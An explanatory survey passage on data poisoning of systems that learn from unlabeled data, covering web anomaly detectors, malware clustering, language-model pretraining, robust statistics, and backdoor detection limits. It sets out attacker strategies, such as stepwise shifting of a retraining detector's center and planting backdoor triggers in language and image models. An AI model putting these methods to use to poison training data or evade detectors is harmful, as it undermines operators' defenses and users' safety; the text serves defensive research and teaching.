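# Why learning from unlabeled data that attackers can influence invites poisoning

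## How learning without labels works and where an attacker gets in

Data poisoning means adding or altering the data a machine learning system learns from in order to change what it learns. It threatens every kind of machine learning, but it takes a particular form when the data is unlabeled, meaning that no person or other trusted source has identified what each example is. Some security software uses unlabeled data to learn what normal network traffic looks like, and other programs use it to sort malicious software into families. The language models behind chatbots use it in the first and largest stage of their training. Most of the examples come from strangers, such as website visitors, people who write malicious software, and anyone who has published a web page. An attacker among them can try to change what the system learns without breaking into anything.

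In supervised learning, every training example comes with a label. Unsupervised learning finds structure in unlabeled data, such as groups of similar examples or a region that holds most of them. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of attacks on machine learning, illustrates the difference with two security tasks. To train a classifier that tells malicious programs from harmless ones, an engineer collects programs already labeled as one or the other, and the learning algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. To find the pattern of normal activity on a network, the engineer has only recordings of traffic, with no labels to indicate what the pattern should be.

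### Where "normal" comes from

An anomaly detector is a program that learns what normal data looks like and flags whatever departs from it. Kruegel and Vigna (2003), in *Anomaly Detection of Web-based Attacks*, built one for web servers. A request to a server can contain values, such as the user name sent to a login page. The detector uses the server's log of past requests to build a profile of every page that takes input. The profile records how long the values usually are, what mix of characters they contain, and which fields appear. For length, the detector computes the average μ and the variance σ². When a new value of length l arrives, it takes σ²/(l − μ)² as an upper bound on the probability that an honest value would be at least that far from the average. An attack that tries to overflow the memory of the program behind the page needs a very long value, so its probability is close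 to zero. The anomaly score of a request is the sum, over all such measures, of one minus the probability.

In a further training step, the detector scores requests against the finished profiles and sets the alarm threshold a margin above the highest score. From then on, it reports every request that scores above the threshold.

No one labels requests as attacks or as honest, so the detector relies on an assumption instead. Kruegel, Vigna and Robertson (2005), in *A multi-model approach to the detection of web-based attacks*, extended the detector and chose its threshold on the assumption that only normal requests arrive during training. But the server logs on which they tested it held many requests from Nimda and Code Red, two worms (programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine). Those requests stayed out of the training data only because the worms targeted a different make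 of server, so the requests failed, and the detector learns only from requests that succeed. This filter would not keep out an attacker whose requests succeed.

*Adaptive Dual-Layer Web Application Firewall (ADL-WAF) Leveraging Machine Learning* (2025) describes a supervised version of the same tool. It also computes features of each request, such as the proportion of letters and digits, but each request in its training set is labeled 1 for an anomaly or 0 for a legitimate request. Whoever prepares the dataset assigns these labels, which a visitor to the site normally cannot do.

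Some recent work still assumes clean training traffic. *BLADE* (2025), a detector for web services, needs only "unlabeled benign traffic data", but somebody must have judged that traffic benign, which in effect puts one label on the whole collection. *WAPP* (2026), a firewall system that learns from live traffic what each field of a web application may contain and blocks everything else, allows for the possibility that even the very first traffic includes attacks. In its simulation of poisoning against unfiltered learning, the malicious requests have passed the existing firewall and drawn a successful response, which makes them eligible as training data. WAPP therefore adds other conditions, including how many distinct addresses sent the requests, how many requests there were and how many hours they cover. Several commercial firewalls that learn from traffic impose similar conditions. These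 conditions measure how widespread a pattern is, which is a reasonable sign that it is legitimate unless an attacker deliberately makes an attack widespread.

Clustering programs group examples by similarity alone. To use *Malheur*, the open-source tool that *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2018) examines, analysts run each sample of malicious software in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the program does. The tool then puts samples with similar records into the same family. A supervised classifier would need every sample's family name beforehand, and such names commonly come from antivirus companies. *Beyond Labeling* (2019) recounts that researchers who cluster malware use those names to grade the clusters afterwards, often by a majority vote among the companies. Even for grading, the vote may be unreliable, since the companies agree most readily on families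 that are already easy to detect. Attackers can influence the clustering because they write the programs being recorded. They can add pointless actions to a program, leaving its harmful function intact, to change which other samples it resembles.

Some detectors also use the groups to reach a verdict. *FlowSH* (2026) clusters traffic to a web server and treats small clusters as suspicious, on the grounds that ordinary visitors far outnumber the automated scanners that probe a site for weaknesses. Using group size in place of a label seems sound for today's scanners, but it makes the verdict depend on a quantity that senders of traffic can influence.

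A language model learns what normal text looks like by predicting it. During training, a program hides the next token of a passage (a word or a piece of one), the model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The program repeats this over an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. Training on unlabeled data by predicting one part of an example from the rest is called self-supervised learning. For language models, this stage is called pretraining, and it is followed by post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and behave safely. A spam filter, by contrast, can learn from messages that people other than the sender have labeled as spam or legitimate mail. In pretraining, whoever writes a web page supplies both the passage and the "correct"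 next token, so the label no longer comes from a separate source.

### What an attacker can change, and when

The attacker's share, written ε, is the fraction of training data that the attacker controls. If m hostile examples join n honest ones, ε = m/(n + m). Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, treat this fraction as an important limit on any attacker. They find it difficult to see how a system could learn anything useful if the attacker had arbitrary control over all the data, and they concentrate on cases where the attacker has limited control.

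The share is still only a rough guide. In the web-server detector, the highest score in the last step of training sets the threshold, so a single odd request then can matter more than many mildly odd ones. Each of the detector's measures adds at most a fixed amount to the score, so the score has a maximum. If one request came close to that maximum during training, the threshold plus its margin would be higher than any later request to that page could score. This follows from the arithmetic of the published design, though a site's operators might well catch such a request by other means.

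The kind of access an attacker has to the training data matters as well as how much of the data they control. Papernot and colleagues distinguish injection, where the attacker adds new examples, from modification, where the attacker alters existing ones. Anyone on the internet can add to a web server's log by sending a request, but editing the log requires access to the machine that stores it, and an intruder with that much access may have little need to poison the data. Injection leaves every honest example in place to influence training, whereas modifying k of n honest examples also removes those k from the honest data and makes the poisoned fraction ε = k/n. The distinction is less clear on the web, where a stranger can publish new pages and also rewrite existing ones on a wiki.

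The standard vocabulary for the rest comes from Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, who sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes and refined the scheme in the 2010 article. (They reserve "attack" for an attack on the learner, and use "intrusion" for an attack on the computers that the learner protects. The distinction is helpful, since the usual purpose of the former is to make way for the latter.)

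The axis of influence separates causative attacks, which act on the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and look for mistakes in the finished system. Poisoning is causative. An exploratory attacker might probe the web server slowly enough to stay within its usual rate of requests, and Kruegel and colleagues concede that a determined individual could evade their rate measure this way. The distinction is clear for a system that learns once but much less so for one that keeps learning, because a request it judges today may be part of its training data tomorrow.

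The axis of security violation separates integrity attacks, which get something harmful through, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. At the login page, an attacker after integrity could send longer and longer user names during training. That raises both μ and σ², so the formula for length gives a hostile value a higher probability. An attacker after availability could fill the log with short, nearly identical names, so that μ and σ² shrink and honest customers with long names look odd. If enough of them set off alarms, the administrator may turn the detector off. The 2006 paper counts both missed attacks and false alarms as damage to availability, while the 2010 article mostly means false alarms.

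The remaining axis, specificity, ranges from targeted attackers, who want one particular intrusion to pass, to indiscriminate attackers, who would accept any. Poisoning meant to lower a system's overall quality is therefore called indiscriminate poisoning. A backdoor, at the targeted end, is behavior learned from poisoned data that appears only when a chosen signal is present, such as a rare phrase in a request to a language model.

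The 2006 paper covers learners with and without labels, and its worked example is an attack on a detector that trains on unlabeled points. Later work focused more on labeled data. The 2010 article assumes that the learner has some way to get true labels, for instance from people who classify the training set by hand, and Papernot and colleagues found in 2016 that work on poisoning dealt almost exclusively with classifiers trained on labeled data. Labels do not make a system safe. In a hypothetical case from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless mail made of the same words in another order. A filter that considers words one at a time cannot tell the two messages apart, so after it retrains on the harmless mail, which is correctly labeled, it lets the spam through. Careful labeling does take one choice away from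 the attacker, who can write the message but cannot choose its label. The case that unlabeled learning is especially vulnerable depends on how much this restriction hinders attackers, which has to be tested empirically.

### Three claims about the exposure

One explanation is that no label anchors what is normal. The web-server detector's idea of an ordinary user name is a summary of the user names it has received, so an attacker who supplies some of them supplies part of the definition. If this is right, trusted reference data, a small set of examples that the operator knows to be free of the attacker's influence, ought to remove much of the exposure. Barreno and colleagues suggested something of the kind in 2006: after training, test the detector on known intrusions and check whether it misses suspiciously many. Provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and who could have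 changed it, might serve too. (What a learner can recover without any such help is a question for statistical theory, which does set limits.)

Other work attributes the vulnerability to retraining on live data. Such a system updates itself from a retraining window, a set number of the most recent examples. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that this kind of learner changes its behavior by design, which gives an adversary a chance to shape the change, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. Papernot and colleagues concluded that learning from a live stream often makes the exposure worse. An attacker can shift the detector a little, wait for the update, and push again from the new position. For detectors that measure distance from an average, researchers have calculated exactly how much effort this takes. However, developers typically pretrain a language model on text they have already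 gathered, with no such loop. If these models prove easy to poison, live retraining cannot be the only cause.

The last claim concerns concept drift (or drift), which is legitimate change over time in the data a system receives. Suppose the site begins to accept e-mail addresses as user names. Values get longer and contain new characters, and a detector that never adapts will raise alarms about ordinary customers. An attacker who slowly lengthens the values produces much the same change in the averages. Barreno and colleagues listed drift among the side effects that might reveal an attack, but left open when it would do so. The strong version of the claim is that nothing in the unlabeled data separates legitimate change from contamination. The weaker version, that separating them takes information operators seldom have, is more plausible but harder to test.

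A proof can establish what is possible for every learner under stated assumptions. A laboratory attack can show that a particular system fails at a particular ε, but only against an attacker with the permissions the experimenters granted. Measurements of the web can show whether outsiders really have those permissions over training data, and reported cases can show whether anyone has used them, but neither will reveal much about poisoning that nobody noticed.

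## What theory says about learning from contaminated data without labels

Statisticians worked on bad data long before anyone attacked a learning program. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) traces robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive some contamination, to papers that Huber, Tukey and Hampel published in the 1960s and 1970s. Huber's model describes the data a learner receives as a mixture:

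P = (1 − ε)X + εN

X is the distribution of clean data, meaning how often each value turns up when everyone is honest. N is any distribution the attacker chooses, and ε is the attacker's share of the data. The learner receives examples from P, the mixture of the two, with nothing to show whether each example came from X or N.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, compare Huber's contamination model with harsher ones. Huber's attacker only adds examples and chooses them without seeing the honest ones, which is a mild form of injection. In the strong contamination model, the attacker inspects all n honest examples and replaces up to εn of them with anything. A method that withstands the strong attacker also withstands Huber's, and an impossibility result proved for Huber's attacker also holds for any stronger one.

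### Why the data alone cannot separate the two parts

Suppose the operator of a login page records the length of 1,000 user names and subtracts eight from each. Nine hundred of the results lie near 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the other hundred lie near 10. An attacker may have sent the hundred long names, in which case ε = 0.1 and the clean average is 0. Or customers may have sent all 1,000 names, with a tenth of them logging in with e-mail addresses, in which case ε = 0 and the clean average is 1. Or an attacker with many machines may have sent the 900 short names and customers only the hundred long ones, in which case ε = 0.9 and the clean average is 10.

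All three histories produce the same log, so no calculation on the log can show which one happened. Most operators would dismiss the last one, probably rightly, but only by relying on a belief about attackers' resources. To dismiss the second, they would need a belief about customers, for instance that the lengths of honest names form a single bell curve. In Huber's equation, many different pairs of X and N give the same P, and only an assumption from outside the data can rule any of them out.

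Even if the operator knows that clean values follow a bell curve with a spread of 1 and that the attacker's share, ε, is exactly 10%, every estimate of the curve's center can still be wrong by an amount proportional to ε, as Diakonikolas and Kane explain. Suppose two such curves have centers 0.28 apart. The outline that follows the higher curve at each point has an area of about 1.11, so scaling it by 0.9 gives a distribution with an area of 1. That distribution is 90% the left-hand curve plus a 10% remainder, and it is also 90% the right-hand curve plus a different 10% remainder. An attacker can supply either remainder, so the operator sees the same data whichever curve is the true one. The safest guess, halfway between the centers, is off by 0.14. Collecting more values would not reduce this error, whereas with clean data the error shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

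Assumptions about the attacker can remove this floor. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) assumes that the bad examples differ from the honest ones only by a shift of their average. If less than half the data is contaminated, enough examples can recover the true average to any accuracy, which is impossible in Huber's model. The number of examples needed grows extremely fast as the permitted error shrinks. An instrument that sometimes adds a constant might produce errors like this, but an attacker has no reason to use only such shifts.

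### Mean, median and the breakdown point

A robust method chooses a summary that bad data can move only a little. In the example, the hundred values near 10 pull the mean from 0 to 1. The median, the middle value when all 1,000 are in order, moves only to about 0.14, because the midpoint now falls at the 500th of the 900 lower values instead of the 450th. If the attacker raises the hundred values from 10 to 1,000, the mean rises to 100 and the median stays where it was. The median's shift of 0.14 equals the unavoidable error computed above, so for bell-shaped data with a single measurement per data point, no method has a smaller worst-case error than the median.

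The difference matters to a detector like Kruegel and Vigna's, whose formula for length, σ²/(l − μ)², gives an upper limit on the probability of a value l. After training on the 900 values alone, μ = 0 and σ² = 1, so the limit for a value of 10 is 0.01. After training on all 1,000, μ = 1 and σ² = 10 (if the hundred also have a spread of about 1), and the limit rises to about 0.12. A detector that used the median and a median-based measure of spread would still treat the long names as outliers.

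But if the hundred are customers with e-mail addresses, the robust detector is the one that fails. The true average is 1, the median misses it by 0.86, and the detector flags a tenth of the honest customers. It discounts the small group regardless of who sent it, because the group's size and position are the only information it has. Where honest data includes real minorities, a detector gains some of its robustness against an attacker by treating those minorities worse.

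The breakdown point of a method is the smallest share of the data an attacker must control to push the method's answer arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean, one sufficiently extreme example is enough, so the breakdown point is effectively zero. For the median, it is one half. No method that estimates a center can do better in general, because an attacker who controls more than half the data can build a copy of the honest data somewhere else, with more points than the original.

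A high breakdown point doesn't rule out harmful shifts, because it measures only how much contamination an estimator can tolerate before its error can grow without limit. If the clean values follow a normal distribution, an attacker who controls 25% of the data can shift the median by 0.43 standard deviations, one who controls 40% can shift it by 0.97, and one who controls 49% by about 2.1. A shift of one standard deviation may be enough to get a hostile request through without triggering an alarm. The breakdown point of a whole procedure is also limited by its weakest step, so replacing the mean with the median would do little for a detector that still sets its threshold at the highest score seen in training.

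### Many measurements at once

Detectors usually measure many things about each example, which gives the attacker an advantage that isn't apparent from any single measurement. With 10,000 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical honest example lies at a distance of about 100 from the mean (the square root of 10,000), because many small deviations add up. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can place every hostile example one standard deviation above the mean on every measurement. No single measurement looks odd, and the total distance is 100, just like an honest example's. But the hostile examples all deviate in the same direction, so together they shift the mean by a distance of 1, which is 1% of 100.

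Taking the median of each measurement separately does not help. Each median moves by only about 0.013, but over 10,000 measurements the shifts combine to an error of about 1.27, slightly worse than the mean's. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the error of this method, and of several other natural generalizations of the median, can grow with the square root of the number of measurements. Tukey's generalization avoids this growth but is intractable to compute in general. Until 2016, computationally practical methods could tolerate only a negligible share of bad examples in data with many measurements.

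That year, two groups of researchers published methods that changed this without trying to identify every hostile example. Hostile examples scattered in random directions largely cancel out, so they have little effect on the mean. To move it far, many of them have to lie in roughly the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction. In the example above, the variance in the attack's direction is about 100, compared with 1 for honest data alone. An algorithm called filtering finds the direction in which the data varies most. If the variance there is close to what clean data would have, the algorithm returns the mean. If the variance is too large, it removes or down-weights the examples furthest out in that direction and repeats the process. It removes some honest examples too, but the analysis guarantees that it removes more hostile ones.

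Some error in the estimated mean remains however many measurements the analyst collects. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that its size depends on what the analyst can assume about the clean data. If an attacker replaces a share ε of the examples and the clean data follows a bell curve with a known spread, the unavoidable error is proportional to ε. If the analyst knows only that extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve, the error is proportional to ε√log(1/ε), and if the analyst knows only that the variance is at most σ², it is proportional to σ√ε. At ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, ignoring constants, these errors are 0.01, about 0.02 and 0.1. With no assumptions, the mean may be impossible to recover. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a family of distributions in which one value, equal to the mean, appears with probability ε and no other value ever repeats. Without an attacker, the learner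 can find the mean by waiting for a repeat, but an attacker who replaces a share ε of the examples can remove the repeats, leaving no way to identify the mean.

These results show that a learner without labels can estimate an average well when an attacker controls a small share of the data, provided it knows roughly how much honest data varies. But operators often train a detector to learn this variation in the first place. If 1% of honest visitors differ from the rest in some consistent way, they produce the same excess variance as an attack, and filtering will begin removing them. The operator also rarely knows ε. In 2026, Luo and Gao worked out how much wider a confidence interval for a single measurement must be when ε is unknown, and *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* studies the same problem for many measurements.

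### When most of the data is hostile

A log from a site that automated scanners visit constantly might contain mostly hostile requests. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied learning when honest examples are in the minority. They point out that if half the data is fake and has the same shape as the real half, only shifted, the learner cannot tell which half is real, so any single answer is a guess. They propose that the learner instead give a short list of answers, with a guarantee that one of them is close to the truth.

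This works because hostile data can pull the answer far only if it looks different from the honest data, and the algorithm can then place it in a group of its own. If one fifth of the data is honest, there is room for only about five groups of that size, so the list can be short. For the mean, the best answer on the list has an error of about σ/√(1 − ε), up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.8 that is roughly 2.2σ, however many measurements there are.

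The learner can then use a small amount of trusted data to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, and they expect about log(m) trusted examples to be enough to choose among m answers, which means a handful for a list of five. Trusted data alone would do far worse. With 10,000 measurements per example, the average of ten trusted examples typically misses the true mean by about 32 spreads, but the same ten examples can pick out an entry within a few spreads of it from a list computed from a huge untrusted dataset. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough lists, which limited this use of trusted data, and that researchers still consider how best to combine the two kinds of data an open question.

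The handful of trusted examples is enough only because the candidate answers are far apart. Deciding whether a particular tenth of the login page's users is honest takes more. If 10% of honest users really have long names, a trusted random sample of ten will contain none of them about 35% of the time. It takes about 30 trusted examples to bring that risk below 5%. For a 1% minority it takes about 300, and for a 0.1% minority about 3,000. So the smaller the group an attacker imitates, the more trusted data the operator needs before the group's absence from the sample is good evidence that it is fake. Where the provenance of the hundred requests is available, tracing a few of them to real customers would be much easier. The trusted sample also has to come from the same distribution as the honest data, and drift can make a good sample obsolete.

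### Whether labels would help

If the trouble is that nothing anchors what is normal, labels should cure it. But supervised learning has a limit of the same kind. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, consider a learner that must sort examples into two classes. With probability ε, an attacker replaces an honest example with anything at all, filed under whichever class the learner asked for. The learner should end up with an error rate below δ on each class, whatever the honest data looks like. They proved that for almost any family of rules worth learning this is impossible unless

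ε < δ/(1 + δ)

An error rate below 10% therefore requires the attacker's share of the data to be below about 9.1%, and an error rate below 1% requires a share below 0.99%. More data or computing power does not change these limits.

The proof uses the same idea as the two bell curves. Suppose a spam filter with a target of δ = 0.1 could be in either of two worlds. In the first, legitimate mail is 90% personal letters and 10% newsletters, while spam is 90% pill advertisements and 10% fake invoices. In the second, the newsletters are spam and the invoices are legitimate. The attacker in the first world adds invoices to the legitimate pile and newsletters to the spam pile, and the attacker in the second does the reverse. When ε = 1/11, the filter sees the same data in both worlds. The legitimate pile has nine parts letters, one part newsletters and one part invoices, and the spam pile has nine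 parts advertisements, one part newsletters and one part invoices. The filter has to guess which world it is in, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of a class.

This is possible because the attacker decides what appears under each label. Random labeling mistakes do far less harm. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts that many efficient learning algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy when labels flip at random, at any rate below one half, but that against an adversary the share of bad examples essentially sets a minimum error.

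Another result from Kearns and Li is the best theoretical support for the claim that learners without labels are worse off. It concerns a learner that, like an anomaly detector, receives examples of only one class. Suppose requests have 100 yes-or-no features, and normal requests are those that satisfy some rule of the form "feature 3 is present and feature 7 is absent". With a target error δ of 10%, such a learner can reach the target only if the attacker controls less than δ/(100 − 1) of the examples, about 0.1%. A learner that receives examples of both classes and finds the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them can reach the target at any share below δ/4, or 2.5%, though searching through every rule may take impractically long.

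The proof shows where the difference comes from. Suppose there are 100 rare kinds of request. Of these, 99 are honest and together make up 10% of normal traffic. The other is an attack, sent as often as each honest kind occurs, so the detector sees 100 equally rare kinds. If it accepts them all, it lets every attack through. If it rejects them all, it rejects 10% of honest traffic and misses its target. If it picks one kind to reject, it has a one in a hundred chance of being right. Reliable examples of the attack would show which kind to reject. This worst case is artificial, since real honest traffic seldom has a pattern that suits an attacker so well, but the operator who sees a small group and cannot tell whether it is hostile faces a similar problem.

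Labels therefore help when they carry information that the attacker did not supply. Even fallible labels can do this, because they can be checked against the examples themselves. *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to clean a labeled training set without trusted reference data. The method models each class as a set of groups and looks for examples that would fit better in another class. If moving a group's examples elsewhere makes the whole dataset simpler to describe, it treats them as poisoned. An attacker who puts the wrong label on a harmful program creates this kind of mismatch. The method worked well on several standard datasets.

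The cross-check assumes that poisoned examples are untypical of the class whose label they carry. The threat model also assumes that the attacker does not know about the defense. Li and colleagues criticize an earlier method because the defender must know in advance which of two classes the attacker poisoned. A defender who guesses wrong may "correct" the clean class to agree with the corrupted one, which is the same as the login-page problem. Correctly labeled poison, like the spammer's harmless message about watches, creates no mismatch.

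So labels seem to anchor a learner in ordinary practice, but not in every case. A label from an independent analyst gives the learner a second source to compare with the content. When one person writes both, as happens with web text in pretraining, the label provides no independent check. A few trusted examples, or a reliable record of where the data came from, might then be more useful than millions of labels from strangers. Theory does not quantify this tradeoff in general, because Kearns and Li's attacker can corrupt labels freely, while many real attackers can choose content but not labels. Their impossibility result need not apply to these weaker attackers, although any guarantee against the stronger attacker also holds against them.

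### Backdoors and natural features

The results on averages concern attackers who shift a summary of the whole dataset. A backdoor leaves that summary almost unchanged, so it is harder to find. Researchers often use methods from robust statistics to look for poisoned examples as outliers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that this is a mistake in principle. Robust statistics starts from a known structure in the clean data, such as a bell curve, and nobody has such a description for photographs. Without one, they argue, there is no way to tell a trigger that an attacker planted from a feature that was already in the data.

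Their demonstrations use ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They pasted realistic hats onto some of the cat pictures and kept the correct labels. A model trained on this data became more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Every altered picture was a plausible photograph of a cat in a hat, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it. They also found a trigger without altering the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture tends to make a model answer "tennis ball". They say this counts as a backdoor by most definitions, though nobody planted it.

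From this they conclude that every defense must assume something. Some defenses depend on poisoned examples forming a separate group in the model's internal representation, but attackers who know this can train against it. Others require the trigger to be small, but a trigger can be as large as a hat. Another approach assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones, which carefully made examples with correct labels can violate. Still others depend on the clean data having features so common that a small number of poisoned examples cannot outweigh them, but useful features are often rare in real collections.

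Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training data. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of the pictures in a small image collection, relabeled those pictures, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their defense removes the examples that carry the strongest feature, and it worked against a range of standard attacks. If an honest feature is stronger than the trigger, they argue that it would have made a better trigger, so the defense has no reason to remove the planted feature instead. That is a fair reply if the aim is to remove whatever an attacker could exploit, but it is less satisfying for an operator who wants to keep honest data, because a rare and informative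 group may have the greatest effect per example.

The argument concerns labeled data, but it applies almost as well to unlabeled data. A defender who has labels can always ignore them, so if poison is indistinguishable from clean data even with labels, removing the labels cannot make it easier to find.

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) ask whether a detector can tell a poisoned training set from a clean one without knowing what kind of attack to expect. They assume the detector knows the exact distribution of the clean data, which amounts to having unlimited trusted reference data. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than random guessing. If the number is finite, the detector needs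 a training set whose size grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples, which is impractical for all but the smallest data. Even for 8×8-pixel black-and-white images, their bound requires more than a billion examples to keep the error at 10% when the attacker's distribution may overlap the honest one by up to a tenth.

For example, suppose all possible pictures are equally likely in clean data, and the attacker uses only a secret tenth of them. A detector can notice this only when pictures start to repeat, which hardly ever happens with so many possible pictures. This attack might do no damage, and the theorem does not require it to. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can succeed against particular kinds of attack. A detector that knows both the clean distribution and the attacker's can run an ordinary statistical test, which becomes more reliable with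 more data.

This limits the optimistic result about trusted data. With only five candidate averages, an operator can choose between them using a few trusted examples. But there are so many possible backdoors that even complete knowledge of clean data cannot rule them all out, so the operator must have some idea of what to look for.

Later work has mostly exposed further assumptions in particular defenses. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that detectors do significantly worse when the attacker trains the backdoor into the model more aggressively or more cautiously than is usual in tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) considers how the tennis-ball problem affects detectors. It notes that a clean model with a natural weakness may look poisoned, and hypothesizes that such weaknesses are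 correlated with false alarms. The report avoids the term "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies intent, but intent leaves no mark in the model for a detector to find.

Another approach is to compare separate runs of the same training instead of looking for oddities in the data. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) proposes this for customers who pay someone else to train a model. The comparison provides independent information about a dishonest trainer. However, if every run reads the same poisoned data, the runs will match and the comparison won't reveal the poisoning.

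*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives an encouraging result for defenders who have examples of the trigger. If the trigger rule enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples, an attacker cannot plant a rule that nobody else can work out, in the way that only the holder of a secret key can sign a message. Training the model to obey the rule is itself a way of learning the rule from examples, so a defender with the model's full internals and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process. A rule too hard to learn cannot be planted this way. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was not. The defender needs representative inputs, each marked as a trigger or not, which usually come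 from deliberate probing or an investigation after an incident. These can be very difficult to obtain if the attacker keeps the triggers rare.

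## What theory says about detectors that retrain on live data

The limits on averages and classifiers apply to a dataset collected once. A detector that retrains on live data gives an attacker repeated chances to shift what it learns. How easy this makes poisoning depends mostly on how much old data the detector keeps and how much honest data arrives during the attack. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated both effects for one simple detector.

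### The attacker's best point

The detector treats every example as a point, a list of measurements. Its center starts as the average of n clean points. It accepts any new point within a fixed radius r of the center and raises an alarm for everything else. Each accepted point joins the training data and shifts the center a little, and rejected points have no effect. The operator sets r by hand. People have used detectors of this kind to find network intrusions and to monitor wireless sensors and jet engines.

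Suppose such a detector checks only the length of user names on a login page. Its center is 8 characters and its radius is 4, so it accepts names of 4 to 12 characters. An attacker needs to send a name of 32 characters. The detector will accept that name once its center has moved 20 characters, or five radii, to 28. The center's displacement is the distance it has moved toward the target, measured in radii.

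Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker can add points but cannot edit or delete any, and always knows where the center is. The center is an average, and anyone who can watch traffic to the same application can compute nearly the same one.

When the detector accepts a point, its center moves 1/n of the way toward that point. A distant point therefore moves the center further than a near one, until the distance exceeds r and the detector rejects the point. So the best distance is exactly r. Where there are many measurements, direction matters too, since only movement toward the target helps the attacker. The best point lies where the line from the center to the target crosses the edge of the normal region. On the login page, that is a name of 12 characters, which moves the center from 8 to 8.004 when n = 1,000. The edge is now at 12.004, and the attacker repeats the step from there. (Names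 have whole numbers of characters, so a real attacker would move somewhat more slowly.)

The acceptance test gives this detector some protection that a plain average lacks, since no accepted point can move the center by more than about r/n. But the normal region moves with the center, so the detector may later accept points it would now reject.

### How fast the center moves

Consider a detector that never forgets anything, and an attacker who sends every point that arrives. The first attack point is one of n + 1 in the training data, so it moves the center by 1/(n + 1) of a radius. The next is one of n + 2. After i attack points, the displacement is

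1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because the sum fits under the curve 1/x between n and n + i, and the area under that part of the curve is ln(1 + i/n). A displacement of D therefore takes at least n(e^D − 1) attack points, which grows exponentially with D because each new point counts for less as the training data accumulates. Nelson and Joseph first proved this exponential growth in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov give their own proof.

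Now suppose the detector has a retraining window of fixed size n. In the version that is easiest to analyze, each update replaces 1/n of the current average with the new point, so a new point's weight is always 1/n, however long the attack has lasted. Each attack point moves the center by 1/n of a radius, so after i points the center has moved exactly i/n radii.

For n = 1,000, the two formulas give these numbers of attack points:

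| Displacement (radii) | Unlimited memory | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 62 | 60 |
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

To get the 32-character name through, the attacker needs about 147,400 names against the detector that keeps all its data and 5,000 against the one with a window. In the top rows, where the target is just beyond the edge of the normal region, the two detectors require nearly the same number of names. Exponential growth helps the defender only when the target lies well outside that region.

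The rule for discarding old points also matters. If the detector removes a random point, the expected displacement is still i/n. Removing the oldest point, as a window of recent examples usually does, should be worse for the defender, because the oldest points are furthest behind the moving center and removing them also pushes it forward. If the attacker keeps sending points at the edge, the center's speed settles at about two radii per window's worth of points, and the five-radius move takes roughly 2,700 names instead of 5,000.

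A detector could instead remove whichever old point lies closest to the new one. Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with a window of 100 points, 500 attack points and between 2 and 100 measurements per point, and the center still moved at a steady rate. With few measurements per point, the damage was comparable to that under unlimited memory, but with many it was slightly worse than under the simple window. Swapping a point for a near neighbor barely moves the average, but when each point has many measurements, even the nearest neighbor is far away, so the swap moves the average by nearly as much as any other.

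In these calculations, the detector updates after every point. If it retrains once a night instead, all the points an attacker sends that day must fall inside the region set the night before, so the center can move by at most one radius per night, no matter how many points arrive. The login-page attack would take at least five nights. Nightly retraining does not prevent the attack, but it gives the operator several chances to notice that the average length of a user name is rising from 8 to 12.

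### When honest data keeps arriving

So far the attacker has sent everything. On a working site, honest points keep arriving and pull the center back. Let ε be the attacker's share of the incoming points, and suppose the center already has a displacement of D. A hostile point pushes it forward by 1/n of a radius. Honest points lie, on average, at the original center, so each pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected change per arrival is therefore

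[ε − (1 − ε)D]/n

This is positive while D is small and falls to zero when D = ε/(1 − ε). The further the attacker moves the center, the harder each honest point pulls, until the two forces balance. Kloft and Laskov show that after i arrivals the expected displacement is

(1 − (1 − (1 − ε)/n)^i) · ε/(1 − ε)

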